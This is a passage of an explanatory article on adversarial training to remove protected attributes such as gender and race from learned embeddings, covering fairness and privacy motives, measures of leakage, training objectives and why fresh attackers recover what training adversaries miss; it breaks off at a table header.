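# Removing protected attributes from learned representations by adversarial training, and what goes wrong when the removal is too strong

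## What does it mean for a representation to hide an attribute?

Attribute removal, also known as concept erasure, is a family of machine-learning techniques that make a neural network's internal description of a person, text or image uninformative about some property of the person, such as gender or ethnicity. These networks usually work in two stages. An *encoder* turns the input into a vector, a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, which is called the *representation* or *embedding* of the input. A smaller component then uses the vector for a task, such as deciding whether a tweet is positive or negative, or whether two photographs show the same face. The property that the representation should not reveal is called the *protected attribute*.

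The best-known technique is adversarial training. While the encoder learns its task, a second classifier, the *adversary*, learns to predict the protected attribute from the embedding, and training rewards the encoder when the adversary predicts badly. If training succeeds, the adversary can do no better than guess. Whether the attribute has then been removed depends on the standard used, and researchers use at least three.

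### Deleting the attribute from the inputs

An engineer who wants a hiring model to ignore gender will probably start by deleting the gender field. This is not enough, because other inputs still predict gender. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) make this point about credit ratings, insurance rates and hiring in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. Text is especially likely to reveal such attributes, because the way people write varies with their age, gender and background.

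Minor details in a résumé can reveal a candidate's ethnicity and gender. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, generated 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants that differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed at the end. They asked 18 large language models to guess each candidate's ethnicity and gender. The models' F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1, were between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, cutting everything except the languages barely changed the ethnicity score of 0.972, but cutting the languages as well lowered it to 0.130. In hiring decisions, the models favoured markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, although the qualifications were identical. The researchers deliberately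 chose stereotyped markers, so real résumés probably reveal less.

One could delete the languages, then the hobbies, and then any other inputs that reveal the attribute. But that requires knowing which inputs carry it, and sometimes nobody does. In 2022, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reported that deep networks could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, which human experts are not thought able to do. It examined candidates including body shape and the distribution of diseases, but found no image feature that explained the result.

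An embedding can reveal an attribute even when the encoder's training task has nothing to do with it. *Beyond Identity* (2020) tested 113 attributes on embeddings from face recognition networks, which were trained only to tell people apart. Classifiers could predict 74 of the attributes, 39 of those easily. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026), a simple classifier predicted sex from the embeddings of five brain-scan models that had not been trained to predict it. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) ranged from 0.68 to 0.95, depending on the model and the dataset.

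### Fairness and privacy

One of the two main reasons to remove the attribute from the embedding is to make later decisions fair. If the embedding contains no information about gender, no decision computed from it alone can depend on gender, whichever classifier is used. This gives *demographic parity*, which means that each group receives each decision at the same rate.

Hiding the attribute does not guarantee equal treatment of the groups among people with the same true label, even on data balanced in both task label and attribute. Elazar and Goldberg argue that it does, but that step of their proof fails. Suppose the task label and the attribute are independent coin flips, and the embedding is a single bit that records whether they match. The bit alone carries no information about the attribute. Among people with a positive label, however, it reveals the attribute completely, so a classifier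 that outputs the bit accepts all of one group and rejects all of the other.

The other reason is privacy. A face recognition system stores an embedding of each enrolled person, called a *template*, and anyone who steals or receives the templates can try to infer attributes that those people never disclosed. One such attribute is ethnic origin, which is a special category of personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026, *TEMPER*). Hospitals face a similar problem when they share embeddings of scans instead of the scans themselves. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies chest X-ray embeddings released for detecting a collapsed lung, from which a recipient might also learn which patients have had a chest tube.

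Language models also produce such vectors. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) fed clinical notes to Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, leaving the patient's recorded race out of the structured input. When they averaged the model's internal vectors over the whole prompt, a linear classifier picked the recorded race out of five options about 32% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The same kind of classifier was right only about 23% of the time when it used the vector at the last position of the prompt. So a claim that a model hides an attribute is too vague to test unless it specifies the vector that someone will store or pass on.

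The two motives also differ in who makes the predictions. An operator worried about fairness often controls the classifier that makes the decisions and can audit those decisions directly, whereas someone worried about privacy doesn't know what classifier a thief will train.

### Three standards of hiding

To measure how well a representation hides an attribute, researchers fix the encoder and then train a new classifier, called an *attacker*, on embeddings with known attributes to predict the attribute. They then test the attacker on other embeddings. *Leakage* is how well the attacker predicts the attribute compared with chance, which is 50% for two equally weighted groups.

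**The training adversary fails.** This standard is the easiest to check, because the adversary's accuracy is available throughout training. It is also the weakest, because it concerns only one classifier, which had to learn from embeddings that kept changing in response to it. In one variant of Öztürk and colleagues' method, the training classifier reached at most 51.8% accuracy on gender, which is close to chance, but a new attacker trained on the finished templates reached at least 62.2%.

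A linear classifier predicts from a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. *Linear guardedness* means that no linear classifier trained on a standard loss predicts the attribute better than a constant guess, which is equivalent to the groups having the same mean embedding. Non-linear classifiers may still recover the attribute, as He and colleagues stress.

A toy case makes the gap plain. Take an embedding with a single coordinate and two groups of equal size. Everyone in group A sits at 0. Half of group B sits at −1 and half at +1. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression, the usual linear classifier, can do no better than to predict fifty-fifty for everyone. A classifier that uses the distance from 0 is right every time. (A cut placed by hand at 0.5 would be right for three people in four, which is why the definition mentions training on a standard loss.)

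Real embeddings show the same pattern. In tests by Öztürk and colleagues on face embeddings with nothing removed, a linear attacker predicted gender with 65.1% accuracy and a non-linear attacker with 95.8%. Anyone who used only the linear attacker would have concluded that the embeddings revealed fairly little about gender.

**Every classifier fails.** For this the embedding and the attribute must be statistically independent. With $h$ for the embedding and $z$ for the attribute, the condition for two groups is

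$$P(h \mid z = 0) = P(h \mid z = 1),$$

that is, the whole cloud of embeddings has the same distribution in both groups, and not merely the same centre. No classifier of any size can then beat a constant guess. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, take protection against all adversaries to be the goal of the field, and find that existing methods remain vulnerable to non-linear ones.

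Privacy requires the embedding to be independent of the attribute, and no experiment can fully confirm that it is. If an attacker reliably beats chance on new people, the embedding leaks the attribute, but if it performs at chance, a different attacker might still succeed. Öztürk and colleagues state this formally by showing that any attacker's prediction error gives a lower bound on the information that the template carries about the attribute, never an upper bound. Any claim of removal therefore depends heavily on the choice of attackers.

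### What later processing can do

A general result of information theory, the *data-processing inequality*, limits what can happen to an embedding after the encoder has produced it. In words: no processing of a fixed embedding can add information about the attribute. In symbols, where $I$ is mutual information (the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another) and $g$ is any function, random or not,

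$$I(z;\, g(h)) \le I(z;\, h).$$

The processing may use the embedding and random noise, but not the person's attribute or other data about that person, since that would bring in information from outside the embedding.

If an embedding has no information about the attribute, then neither does any score, decision or compressed copy computed from it. A standard that covers only some classifiers doesn't guarantee this, because a later step can turn a pattern those classifiers miss into one they detect. In the toy case above, squaring the coordinate puts all of group A at 0 and all of group B at 1. This leaves the amount of information about the group unchanged but raises the linear classifier's accuracy from chance to 100%.

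So the inequality limits information, not the accuracy of a particular attacker with a particular amount of data, and measured leakage can rise after a step that added no information. The word "fixed" is a second restriction. Two encoders trained with different settings produce different embeddings of the same photograph, and neither embedding is a processed version of the other. The inequality implies that neither can carry more information about the attribute than the photograph does, but which of the two carries more has to be determined by experiment.

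### The tweet experiments

Much of what researchers know about how adversarial removal fails goes back to Elazar and Goldberg's 2018 experiments. The networks are small and dated by current standards, but the experimental design is clean. The encoder is a one-layer LSTM, a network that reads a tweet word by word and outputs its final state as the embedding. A classifier with one hidden layer then uses the embedding for one of two tasks. In the sentiment task, it predicts whether the tweet originally contained positive or negative emojis. In the mention task, it predicts whether the tweet addressed another user. The researchers removed the emojis and user mentions beforehand so that the classifier could not read the answer directly from the text.

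The protected attributes are race, gender and age, each reduced to two groups. For race, Elazar and Goldberg used 166,000 training tweets and 10,000 test tweets from a corpus labeled using each author's location and choice of words. The labels separate African-American English from Standard American English, and stand in for race. Because they are based partly on word choice, the language of the tweets predicts them unusually well. The gender and age labels come from manual annotation of 436 Twitter users, with 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing.

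Every combination of task label and attribute was equally common in the data. Chance is therefore 50%, and the encoder could not improve at its task merely by using race or gender as a stand-in for the answer. The attributes leaked all the same:

| Task and attribute | Task accuracy | Leakage, no removal | Accuracy of a network trained on the attribute itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% | 64.5% | 83.9% |
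| Mention, race | 81.2% | 71.5% | 83.9% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% | 59.4% | 64.8% |

The last column is a rough ceiling for this kind of network. For gender and age, an embedding trained for something else retains more than half of the achievable advantage over chance, so those figures are less modest than they look.

Leakage can be worse when the training data is unbalanced. Elazar and Goldberg also built skewed datasets in which, for example, one group supplied 80% of the tweets in one task class and 20% in the other, much as women might be scarce among the managers in a set of CVs. Race leakage in the sentiment task rose from 64.5% to 73.5%, even though they trained and tested the attacker on balanced data. They also tried DeepMoji, an existing encoder trained to predict emojis on 1.2 billion tweets. Attackers recovered race from its embeddings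 with 84.7% accuracy, and gender and age with about 67%.

### The face experiments

Öztürk and colleagues use a face recognition network that was trained with a method called ArcFace. The network turns each photograph into an embedding of 512 numbers. They leave the network unchanged, because retraining a deployed system changes every embedding and forces everyone to enrol again. A removal method then learns a transformation of the embeddings, and the system stores and compares the transformed embeddings.

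The removal methods that need training use VGGFace2, a collection of about 3.1 million images of 8,631 people. The attackers train on transformed templates from the same collection but are tested on other people, from the IJB-C dataset for gender and the RFW dataset for ethnicity, where four groups make the chance level 25%. The tests need different people because removal can protect only those whom the attacker has not yet labelled. Gender is fixed for each person in the data, so an attacker who already has a labelled template of someone can match it to that person's other templates and read off the label.

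The utility of a template is its *true match rate*, the share of same-person comparisons that the system accepts. Öztürk and colleagues mainly compare results at a threshold where the system wrongly accepts one in a thousand pairs of different people. With no removal, the true match rate on IJB-C is 97.6%, and their strongest attacker predicts gender with 96.0% balanced accuracy and ethnicity with 90.0%.

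An ideal method would lower the accuracy of gender prediction from 96.0% to 50% and leave verification accuracy at 97.6%. Öztürk and colleagues show that no method can fully achieve both, because a template that identifies its owner with certainty also determines the owner's gender and so cannot be independent of it. Removing gender therefore lowers verification accuracy, by an amount that depends on the method.

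## How does a training objective push an attribute out of a representation?

An encoder normally learns to reduce the *task loss*, a number that is high when the network performs its task badly. Adversarial removal adds a second number, the adversary's loss, which the adversary learns to lower and the encoder learns to raise.

### The two objectives

Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the task label, $z$ the protected attribute and $h = f_\theta(x)$ the embedding, where $\theta$ stands for the encoder's adjustable weights. A task classifier with weights $\psi$ predicts $y$ from $h$, with loss $L_{\text{task}}$. The adversary, with weights $\phi$, turns $h$ into a probability $q_\phi(z \mid h)$ for each group. Its loss is the *cross-entropy*

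$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta, \phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_\phi(z \mid h)\right],$$

which is small when the adversary gives high probability to each person's true group. With two groups of equal size, an adversary that answers fifty-fifty for everyone has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693 (logarithms here are natural). An adversary that gives the true group a probability of only 1% has a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes cost far more than doubt.

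Training looks for weights that solve two problems at once:

$$\min_{\phi}\; L_{\text{adv}}(\theta, \phi), \qquad \min_{\theta,\,\psi}\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta, \psi) - \lambda\, L_{\text{adv}}(\theta, \phi).$$

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's objective improves when the adversary's loss goes up. The *removal weight* λ sets how much the adversary's loss counts relative to the task loss. With λ = 2, a change that raises the adversary's loss by 0.01 improves the objective if it raises the task loss by less than 0.02. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) gave the objective this form in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. Edwards and Storkey (2016) point out in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* that without the task loss, the encoder could give everyone the same embedding.

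A training objective can use a fixed limit instead of a weight between the adversary's loss and the task loss. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (Kairouz, Liao and colleagues, 2019) maximises the adversary's loss while keeping the average distortion of the data below a fixed bound. This suits a data holder who has no task loss to minimise because they don't know what tasks the recipients will have.

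### One training step

Networks learn by *gradient descent*. The computer works out how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly (the gradient), then moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. *Backpropagation* computes these gradients by working backwards from the loss through the layers.

Standard software updates all the weights it reaches to lower one loss, but here the adversary needs to lower the loss while the encoder needs to raise it. Ganin and Lempitsky solve this with a *gradient reversal layer*, which sits between the encoder and the adversary and has no weights of its own. One training step with it goes as follows.

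1. The encoder computes embeddings for a small batch of examples. The task classifier receives them directly. The adversary receives them through the reversal layer, which passes them on unchanged.
2. Both classifiers make their predictions, and the computer adds up the two losses.
3. Backpropagation through the adversary gives the gradients for the adversary's own weights, which need no correction. It also gives the gradient for the embedding, and the reversal layer multiplies that by −λ.
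4. The encoder receives the reversed gradient plus the ordinary gradient from the task classifier.

With learning rate $\mu$, the updates are

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \mu \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \phi}, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi - \mu \frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \psi}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta}\right).$$

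Without the factor −λ, as Ganin and Lempitsky note, the same procedure would make the groups easier to tell apart.

We can see what happens in a model with two weights, $w$ in the encoder and $v$ in the adversary. The data consist of two people, one from group 1 with input $x = 1$ and one from group 0 with input $x = -1$. The encoder computes $h = wx$, and the adversary gives group 1 the probability $\sigma(vh)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. There is no task loss, and both weights start at 1. The adversary then gives each person's true group a probability of 0.731, for a loss of 0.313. The gradient of that loss is −0.269 for both weights. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 1, $v$ rises to 1.027, and $w$, whose gradient is reversed, falls to 0.973. The change in $v$ alone would have lowered the loss to 0.306, and the change in $w$ alone would have raised it to 0.321. Together they leave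 it at 0.313. The adversary's loss can therefore stay flat while both networks are still changing.

At the start of training the adversary is untrained, and its gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raised λ gradually from 0 to 1, using $\lambda = 2/(1 + e^{-10p}) - 1$, where $p$ is the fraction of training completed. λ reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a later account of the method, the layer multiplies the gradient by −1 and λ weights the adversary's loss instead. With plain gradient descent, a small λ then also slows the adversary's own learning.

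Many implementations update the two networks in turn. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) describes training a network to generate images against a classifier that distinguishes them from real ones. The method allows several classifier updates for each generator update, but the paper's experiments used one because that took the least computation. Öztürk and colleagues use three classifier updates. Edwards and Storkey alternated strictly by default. They also tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above, say, 90% and pausing the encoder when that accuracy fell below 60%, which sometimes helped.

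One reason to hold back a strong adversary is that it can leave the encoder with a weak training signal. If the adversary gives the true group a probability $p$, the gradient of its loss with respect to its raw score has size $1 - p$. At $p = 0.99$ that is only 0.01, so the signal is weakest when the embedding reveals the most about the group. Goodfellow and colleagues met the same problem early in the training of their generator. With two groups, their remedy amounts to training the encoder to lower the adversary's loss on swapped labels, $-\log(1-p)$, whose gradient has size $p$, here 0.99. Ganin and Lempitsky tried this and saw no significant improvement.

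### Where the method came from

Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, used the sign flip before any of this work, to train a network whose output units would carry statistically independent information. Each unit had a predictor that learned to predict its value from the other units, while the unit learned to make that prediction fail. The experiments computed the gradients for both in one pass, then used descent for the predictors and ascent for the units. There was no protected attribute, since every unit had to be unpredictable from the rest. Schmidhuber already found that predictors with a hidden layer gave better results. If one unit is the exclusive-or of two others, a linear predictor can't detect the connection, so training doesn't push the units to remove it.

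Goodfellow and colleagues described predictability minimisation as a side condition on a network learning some other task. Schmidhuber (2019) disputed this in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, arguing that the contest between the networks was the only training criterion in the 1990s experiments.

Ganin and Lempitsky applied the idea to embeddings to train a classifier that worked on two kinds of images when only one kind was labelled, a purpose unrelated to fairness or privacy. Their $z$ recorded which kind an image was. On handwritten digits pasted over colour photographs, a network trained only on plain digits was right 57.5% of the time, and adversarial training raised this to 81.5%. (Training on labelled examples of the pasted digits gave 98.9%.) The method failed to adapt a classifier from plain digits to photographed house numbers. For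 this purpose, hiding the source of an image is only a means, and some remaining leakage does no harm if the digits are classified correctly. Ganin and Lempitsky could reasonably treat a high adversary error as a good sign when they chose their settings.

Edwards and Storkey, who credit both Schmidhuber and Ganin's group, replaced the image source with a protected attribute. In one experiment, the task was to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute was gender. A decoder also had to reconstruct each record from the encoder's embedding, to keep the embedding useful for other tasks. Two years later, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, considered a data owner who sells embeddings to companies, some indifferent to fairness and some determined to discriminate.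 The adversary represents a company that is determined to discriminate. If even that company cannot treat the groups very differently, neither can the indifferent ones. This argument requires a link between the adversary's success and how differently a company can treat the groups.

### What an ideal adversary measures

Hold the encoder fixed, and give the adversary unlimited data and capacity. Let $p_0(h)$ and $p_1(h)$ be the densities of the embeddings in two groups of equal size. The best guess for any embedding is the group with the higher density at that point, and this guess is right with probability

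$$\frac{1}{2}\int \max(p_0, p_1)\, dh = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(p_0, p_1), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(p_0, p_1) = \frac{1}{2}\int |p_0 - p_1|\, dh.$$

The equality holds because the larger of two numbers is their average plus half their difference. TV, the *total variation distance*, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) proves the equivalent result that the lowest possible balanced error is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$. A real classifier does no better than the ideal one, so twice its accuracy minus 1 is a lower bound on TV. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) derives this bound for image generators.

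Suppose the embedding is a single number, distributed as $N(0.25, 1)$ in one group and $N(-0.25, 1)$ in the other. These bell curves have equal width and their centres are half a standard deviation apart, so they mostly overlap. The best rule for guessing the group is to choose the first if the number is above zero and the second if it is below. For members of either group, this guess is correct with probability $\Phi(0.25) = 0.599$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The total variation distance between the groups is 0.197. Elazar and Goldberg's attackers reached about 60% accuracy for gender and age on tweets before any removal.

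An accuracy of 59.9% still allows a large disparity between the groups. Madras and colleagues show that the total variation distance is also the largest difference between the groups' acceptance rates, over all decision rules that use only the embedding. In the example, a rule that accepts everyone above zero accepts 59.9% of one group and 40.1% of the other. The ratio of those rates is 0.67, well below the four-fifths that del Barrio and colleagues cite as a legal benchmark for disparate impact. Small differences also add up across coordinates. If an embedding had 100 independent coordinates, each with the same half-unit difference, the best accuracy would be $\Phi(2.5)$, or 99.4%.

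Training usually uses the cross-entropy, because accuracy jumps as predictions cross the cut and gives no useful gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues show that the ideal adversary then outputs the true probability of each group, $p_1(h)/(p_0(h) + p_1(h))$ for group 1. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{adv}}^{*} = \log 2 - \mathrm{JSD}(p_0, p_1),$$

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_0, p_1) = \frac{1}{2}\int p_0 \log\frac{p_0}{m}\, dh + \frac{1}{2}\int p_1 \log\frac{p_1}{m}\, dh, \qquad m = \frac{p_0 + p_1}{2}.$$

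(They write the result as $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}$, for a sum over the two groups with the opposite sign. Dividing by −2 gives the form above.) The *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, JSD, compares each group's distribution with the average of the two. It lies between 0 and log 2, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains. For groups of equal size it is the mutual information between the attribute and the embedding. Against an ideal adversary, the encoder therefore minimises

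$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{JSD}(p_0, p_1) - \lambda \log 2.$$

The last term is constant, which leaves the task loss plus a penalty on the difference between the groups, called a *distinguishability loss*. The result depends on the adversary's loss function. Kairouz and colleagues show that if the adversary is trained to minimise its number of wrong guesses, the encoder instead minimises the probability that the adversary's best guess is correct.

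Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence both belong to the family of *f-divergences*, which *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) uses to analyse fair representations. Both are zero only when the two distributions are the same, but they shrink at different rates:

| Distance between the centres | Best accuracy | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Ideal adversary's loss |
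|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 0.197 | 0.0303 | 0.663 |
| 0.25 | 55.0% | 0.099 | 0.0078 | 0.685 |
| 0.125 | 52.5% | 0.050 | 0.0019 | 0.691 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

Halving the distance halves the attacker's advantage over chance but divides the divergence by about four, so the incentive to remove the attribute weakens as removal nears completion. Suppose that a remaining distance of 0.25 lowers the task loss by 0.01. With λ = 1, the penalty for keeping that distance is only 0.0078, so the encoder's total loss is lower if it keeps it. With λ = 2, the penalty is 0.0155, and the total loss is lower if the encoder removes it. This is a good reason to raise λ when the goal is an attacker accuracy of 52% rather than 55%. The table also shows that the adversary's loss is a poor guide to how much of the attribute remains, since a loss of 0.663, only 4% below the chance level, corresponds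 to an accuracy of 59.9%.

Madras and colleagues use an adversary objective that targets total variation directly. If $q(h)$ is the adversary's guess, 0 or 1, the adversary maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[1 - q(h) \mid z = 0] + \mathbb{E}[q(h) \mid z = 1] - 1,$$

and the largest possible value is the total variation distance. In practice $q$ has to take values between 0 and 1 so that gradients exist. The formula averages within each group first, which matters when the groups differ in size. If 90% of people belong to one group, an adversary that always names that group is 90% accurate, but scores 0 here.

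Madras and colleagues also give the adversary the true label when the goal is fairness among people who share that label. In the previous section's coin-flip example, the embedding records only whether label and group match, so an adversary that has the label can always work out the group.

All these equations assume an ideal adversary. A real one has a higher loss than $L_{\text{adv}}^{*}$, so the difference between log 2 and its loss understates the divergence. Goodfellow and colleagues' convergence proof likewise assumes that the classifier reaches its optimum after every change to the generator. Schmidhuber notes in his 2019 review that the known proofs for ordinary gradient descent guarantee only stable equilibria, which may not be the best solutions.

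### Rewarding doubt instead of error

An adversary that lags behind the encoder can do worse than chance, and the reversed loss rewards the encoder for this. In the two-weight model, repeated small steps move $w$ down from 1 to 0 while $v$ climbs to about 1.41. At $w = 0$ both people have the same embedding, the adversary's loss is 0.693 and the attribute is gone. But the reversed gradient is not zero there, and the next step takes $w$ to about −0.07. The adversary now predicts the wrong group for both people, and its loss rises to 0.744. This improves the encoder's objective, although a new attacker could tell the two people apart perfectly by reversing the adversary's predictions. The adversary eventually catches up, and the weights keep circling the solution.

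In 2019, Roy and Boddeti, in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, found the same circling in a similar model, with one weight each for the encoder, the adversary and the task classifier. They proposed to reward the adversary's uncertainty in place of its error:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\psi}\; L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[H\big(q_\phi(\cdot \mid h)\big)\right], \qquad H(q) = -\sum_{z} q(z) \log q(z).$$

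$H$ is the *entropy* of the adversary's prediction, which is largest when all groups get the same probability. The adversary still trains to lower its cross-entropy. In the two-weight model, the entropy is at its maximum at $w = 0$, where its gradient vanishes, so the encoder has no reason to go further. Roy and Boddeti's model also converged with the entropy objective. (With a different form of adversary, both objectives converged.)

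The reversed loss has another weakness when there are three groups. Roy and Boddeti compare the predictions (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) for someone from the first group. Both have the same cross-entropy, because it depends only on the probability of the true group. Yet the first prediction gives the third group a higher probability than the second group, while the even prediction is uninformative. Their entropies are 1.01 and 1.10, so the entropy objective scores the even prediction higher. It also needs no attribute labels to update the encoder, so the encoder can learn from people whose group is unrecorded.

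Their small experiment on synthetic data also favours entropy training. Each data point had a shape, which the representation was meant to preserve, and a colour, which it was meant to hide. A logistic-regression attacker identified the colour 63% of the time after entropy training and 70% after training with the reversed loss. The experiment used one toy dataset and a linear attacker, so this difference is weak evidence about larger systems. The argument about overshooting is a stronger reason to prefer entropy training.

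Öztürk and colleagues use the entropy objective for face templates, and they prove when it measures what it should. Suppose the $m$ groups are equally common and the classifier outputs the true probability of each group given the template. Then

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[H\big(q(\cdot \mid h)\big)\right] = I(z; h) - \log m,$$

so minimising the entropy term minimises the mutual information between attribute and template. The optimal classifier is essential to this result. One that answers fifty-fifty for everyone has the highest possible entropy even if the template reveals gender completely. Because the classifier only approximates the optimum during training, Öztürk and colleagues treat the term only as a stand-in for the information.

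For an ideal adversary, the average entropy equals the cross-entropy (0.663 in the first row of the table), so Roy and Boddeti's objective and the reversed loss have the same value. Entropy can have a practical advantage only when the adversary is imperfect, as it always is in real training.

### Comparing the groups by formula

A formula can also measure the difference between the groups, with no second network to train. The simplest penalty is the squared distance between the group means,

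$$\left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}[h \mid z = 0] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid z = 1]\, \right\rVert^2.$$

Ganin and Lempitsky call mean matching a "first-order" approximation to their own method. Mean matching can't detect the difference between the groups in the toy case from the previous section, where group A sits at 0 and group B is split between −1 and +1, because both means are 0. Matching higher *moments* as well (the averages of $h^2$, $h^3$ and so on) does detect it, because the average of $h^2$ is 0 in group A and 1 in group B. PFRNet, one of the face methods that Öztürk and colleagues reimplemented, divides an embedding into an identity part and an attribute part and matches the moments of the identity part across groups. Their version matches the first two moments.

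Two different distributions can agree on any given finite list of moments. Suppose one group follows the standard normal distribution and the other takes the values −1 and +1 equally often. Their means, variances and third moments agree, and their fourth moments are 3 and 1. If training matches only the first three moments, an attacker can still identify the group every time by checking whether the value is exactly ±1. Matching each coordinate separately also misses differences in how coordinates relate to each other. Suppose two coordinates each take the values −1 and +1 equally often, but are always equal in one group and always opposite in the other. Every moment of each single coordinate agrees across the groups, and only the product of the two coordinates, which is 1 in the first group and −1 in the second, distinguishes them.

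*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) closes these gaps in principle. It compares embeddings in pairs, using a *kernel* $k$ that measures how close two embeddings are. A common choice is $k(a, b) = \exp(-\lVert a - b\rVert^2 / 2s^2)$, where $s$ is the width of the kernel. With $h_0, h_0'$ drawn independently from one group and $h_1, h_1'$ from the other,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(h_0, h_0')] + \mathbb{E}[k(h_1, h_1')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(h_0, h_1)].$$

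If people are on average as close to members of the other group as to members of their own, the terms cancel. The calculation compares the two groups' means after the kernel expands each embedding into infinitely many features. With this kernel, the result is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The width still matters strongly. In the toy case with groups at 0 and ±1, the squared discrepancy is 0.355 for $s = 1$ but only 0.00007 for $s = 10$, because the wide kernel has nearly the same value for every pair of points. A very narrow kernel causes the opposite problem. At $s = 0.1$ the discrepancy is large, at 1.5, but the kernel is almost zero between any two distinct points, so moving the embeddings slightly barely changes the discrepancy and training gets almost no direction from it. An adversary avoids this choice of width by learning which differences to look for, but it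 has to keep up with the encoder. Edwards and Storkey describe MMD as the kernel-based alternative to their adversary and leave open when each is preferable.

*Deep Fair Learning* (2025) uses a more recent penalty, *distance covariance*. It measures whether people whose embeddings are far apart also tend to have attributes that are far apart, and it is zero only when embedding and attribute are independent. Because it uses distances between attribute values, it can handle an attribute such as age in years without dividing people into groups. It still needs a removal weight, and the paper's analysis shows that if this weight is fixed, even the encoder that best satisfies the combined objective may predict the task label less well than an unrestricted one, however much data it trains on.

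## Why can a new attacker succeed when the training adversary fails?

The adversary's loss depends on its current weights as well as on the embeddings, and it learned those weights from embeddings that the encoder has since changed. The encoder can therefore satisfy the removal objective without deleting the attribute, by encoding it in a form that the adversary does not detect with its current weights. By contrast, a fixed formula such as distance covariance gives the same value for the same embeddings, regardless of how the encoder was trained.

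### Beating one set of weights

Take an embedding with two coordinates, $h = (h_1, h_2)$, and a linear adversary that gives group 1 the probability $p = \sigma(v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2)$. For one person, the gradient of its loss with respect to the embedding is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial h} = (p - z)\,(v_1, v_2),$$

which always points along the adversary's own weights. If $v_2 = 0$, the encoder gets no signal about the second coordinate, whatever that coordinate contains.

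Suppose everyone in group 1 has the embedding $(1, 0)$, everyone in group 0 has $(-1, 0)$, and the adversary's weights are $(2, 0)$. The adversary gives each person's true group a probability of 0.881. If the encoder then changes the embeddings to $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, the adversary's score becomes 0 for everyone and its loss rises to 0.693, as it would if the encoder had erased the attribute. But a new classifier with weights $(0, 2)$ would again give the true group a probability of 0.881. If the attribute helps with the task, as dialect might help with predicting sentiment, moving it to another direction will give a lower task loss than deleting it.

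The adversary can learn to use the second coordinate, but only slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, its first update raises $v_2$ from 0 to 0.05, which raises the probability of the true group to only 0.512. Getting back to 0.881 takes more than 80 updates, even with the embeddings fixed. In adversarial training, the encoder moves again after every update or every few. A tiny move is enough to cancel the adversary's first update, because the adversary still has a weight of 2 on the first coordinate. Shifting group 1 to −0.025 and group 0 to +0.025 on that coordinate brings every score back to zero, while the second coordinate still separates the groups perfectly.

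A new attacker learns the same task as the training adversary, but with the encoder frozen, so it can take as many updates as it needs. It can also use information that the adversary misses. In a face embedding of 512 numbers, a linear adversary's score depends on only one direction, so differences along the 511 perpendicular directions don't affect it. A non-linear adversary can respond to differences in more directions, but at any moment it is still one fixed function, and the encoder only has to make that function's output uninformative.

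### The gap in the tweet experiments

This argument shows that a gap is possible, but not that it is large. Elazar and Goldberg first clearly demonstrated the gap with their tweet encoders. When they trained the sentiment encoder against a race adversary, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and fluctuated there for the rest of training, ending at 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. They then froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets, and it reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%.

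The other combinations of task and attribute gave the same pattern:

| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, before and after removal | Leakage, before and after removal | Adversary's distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
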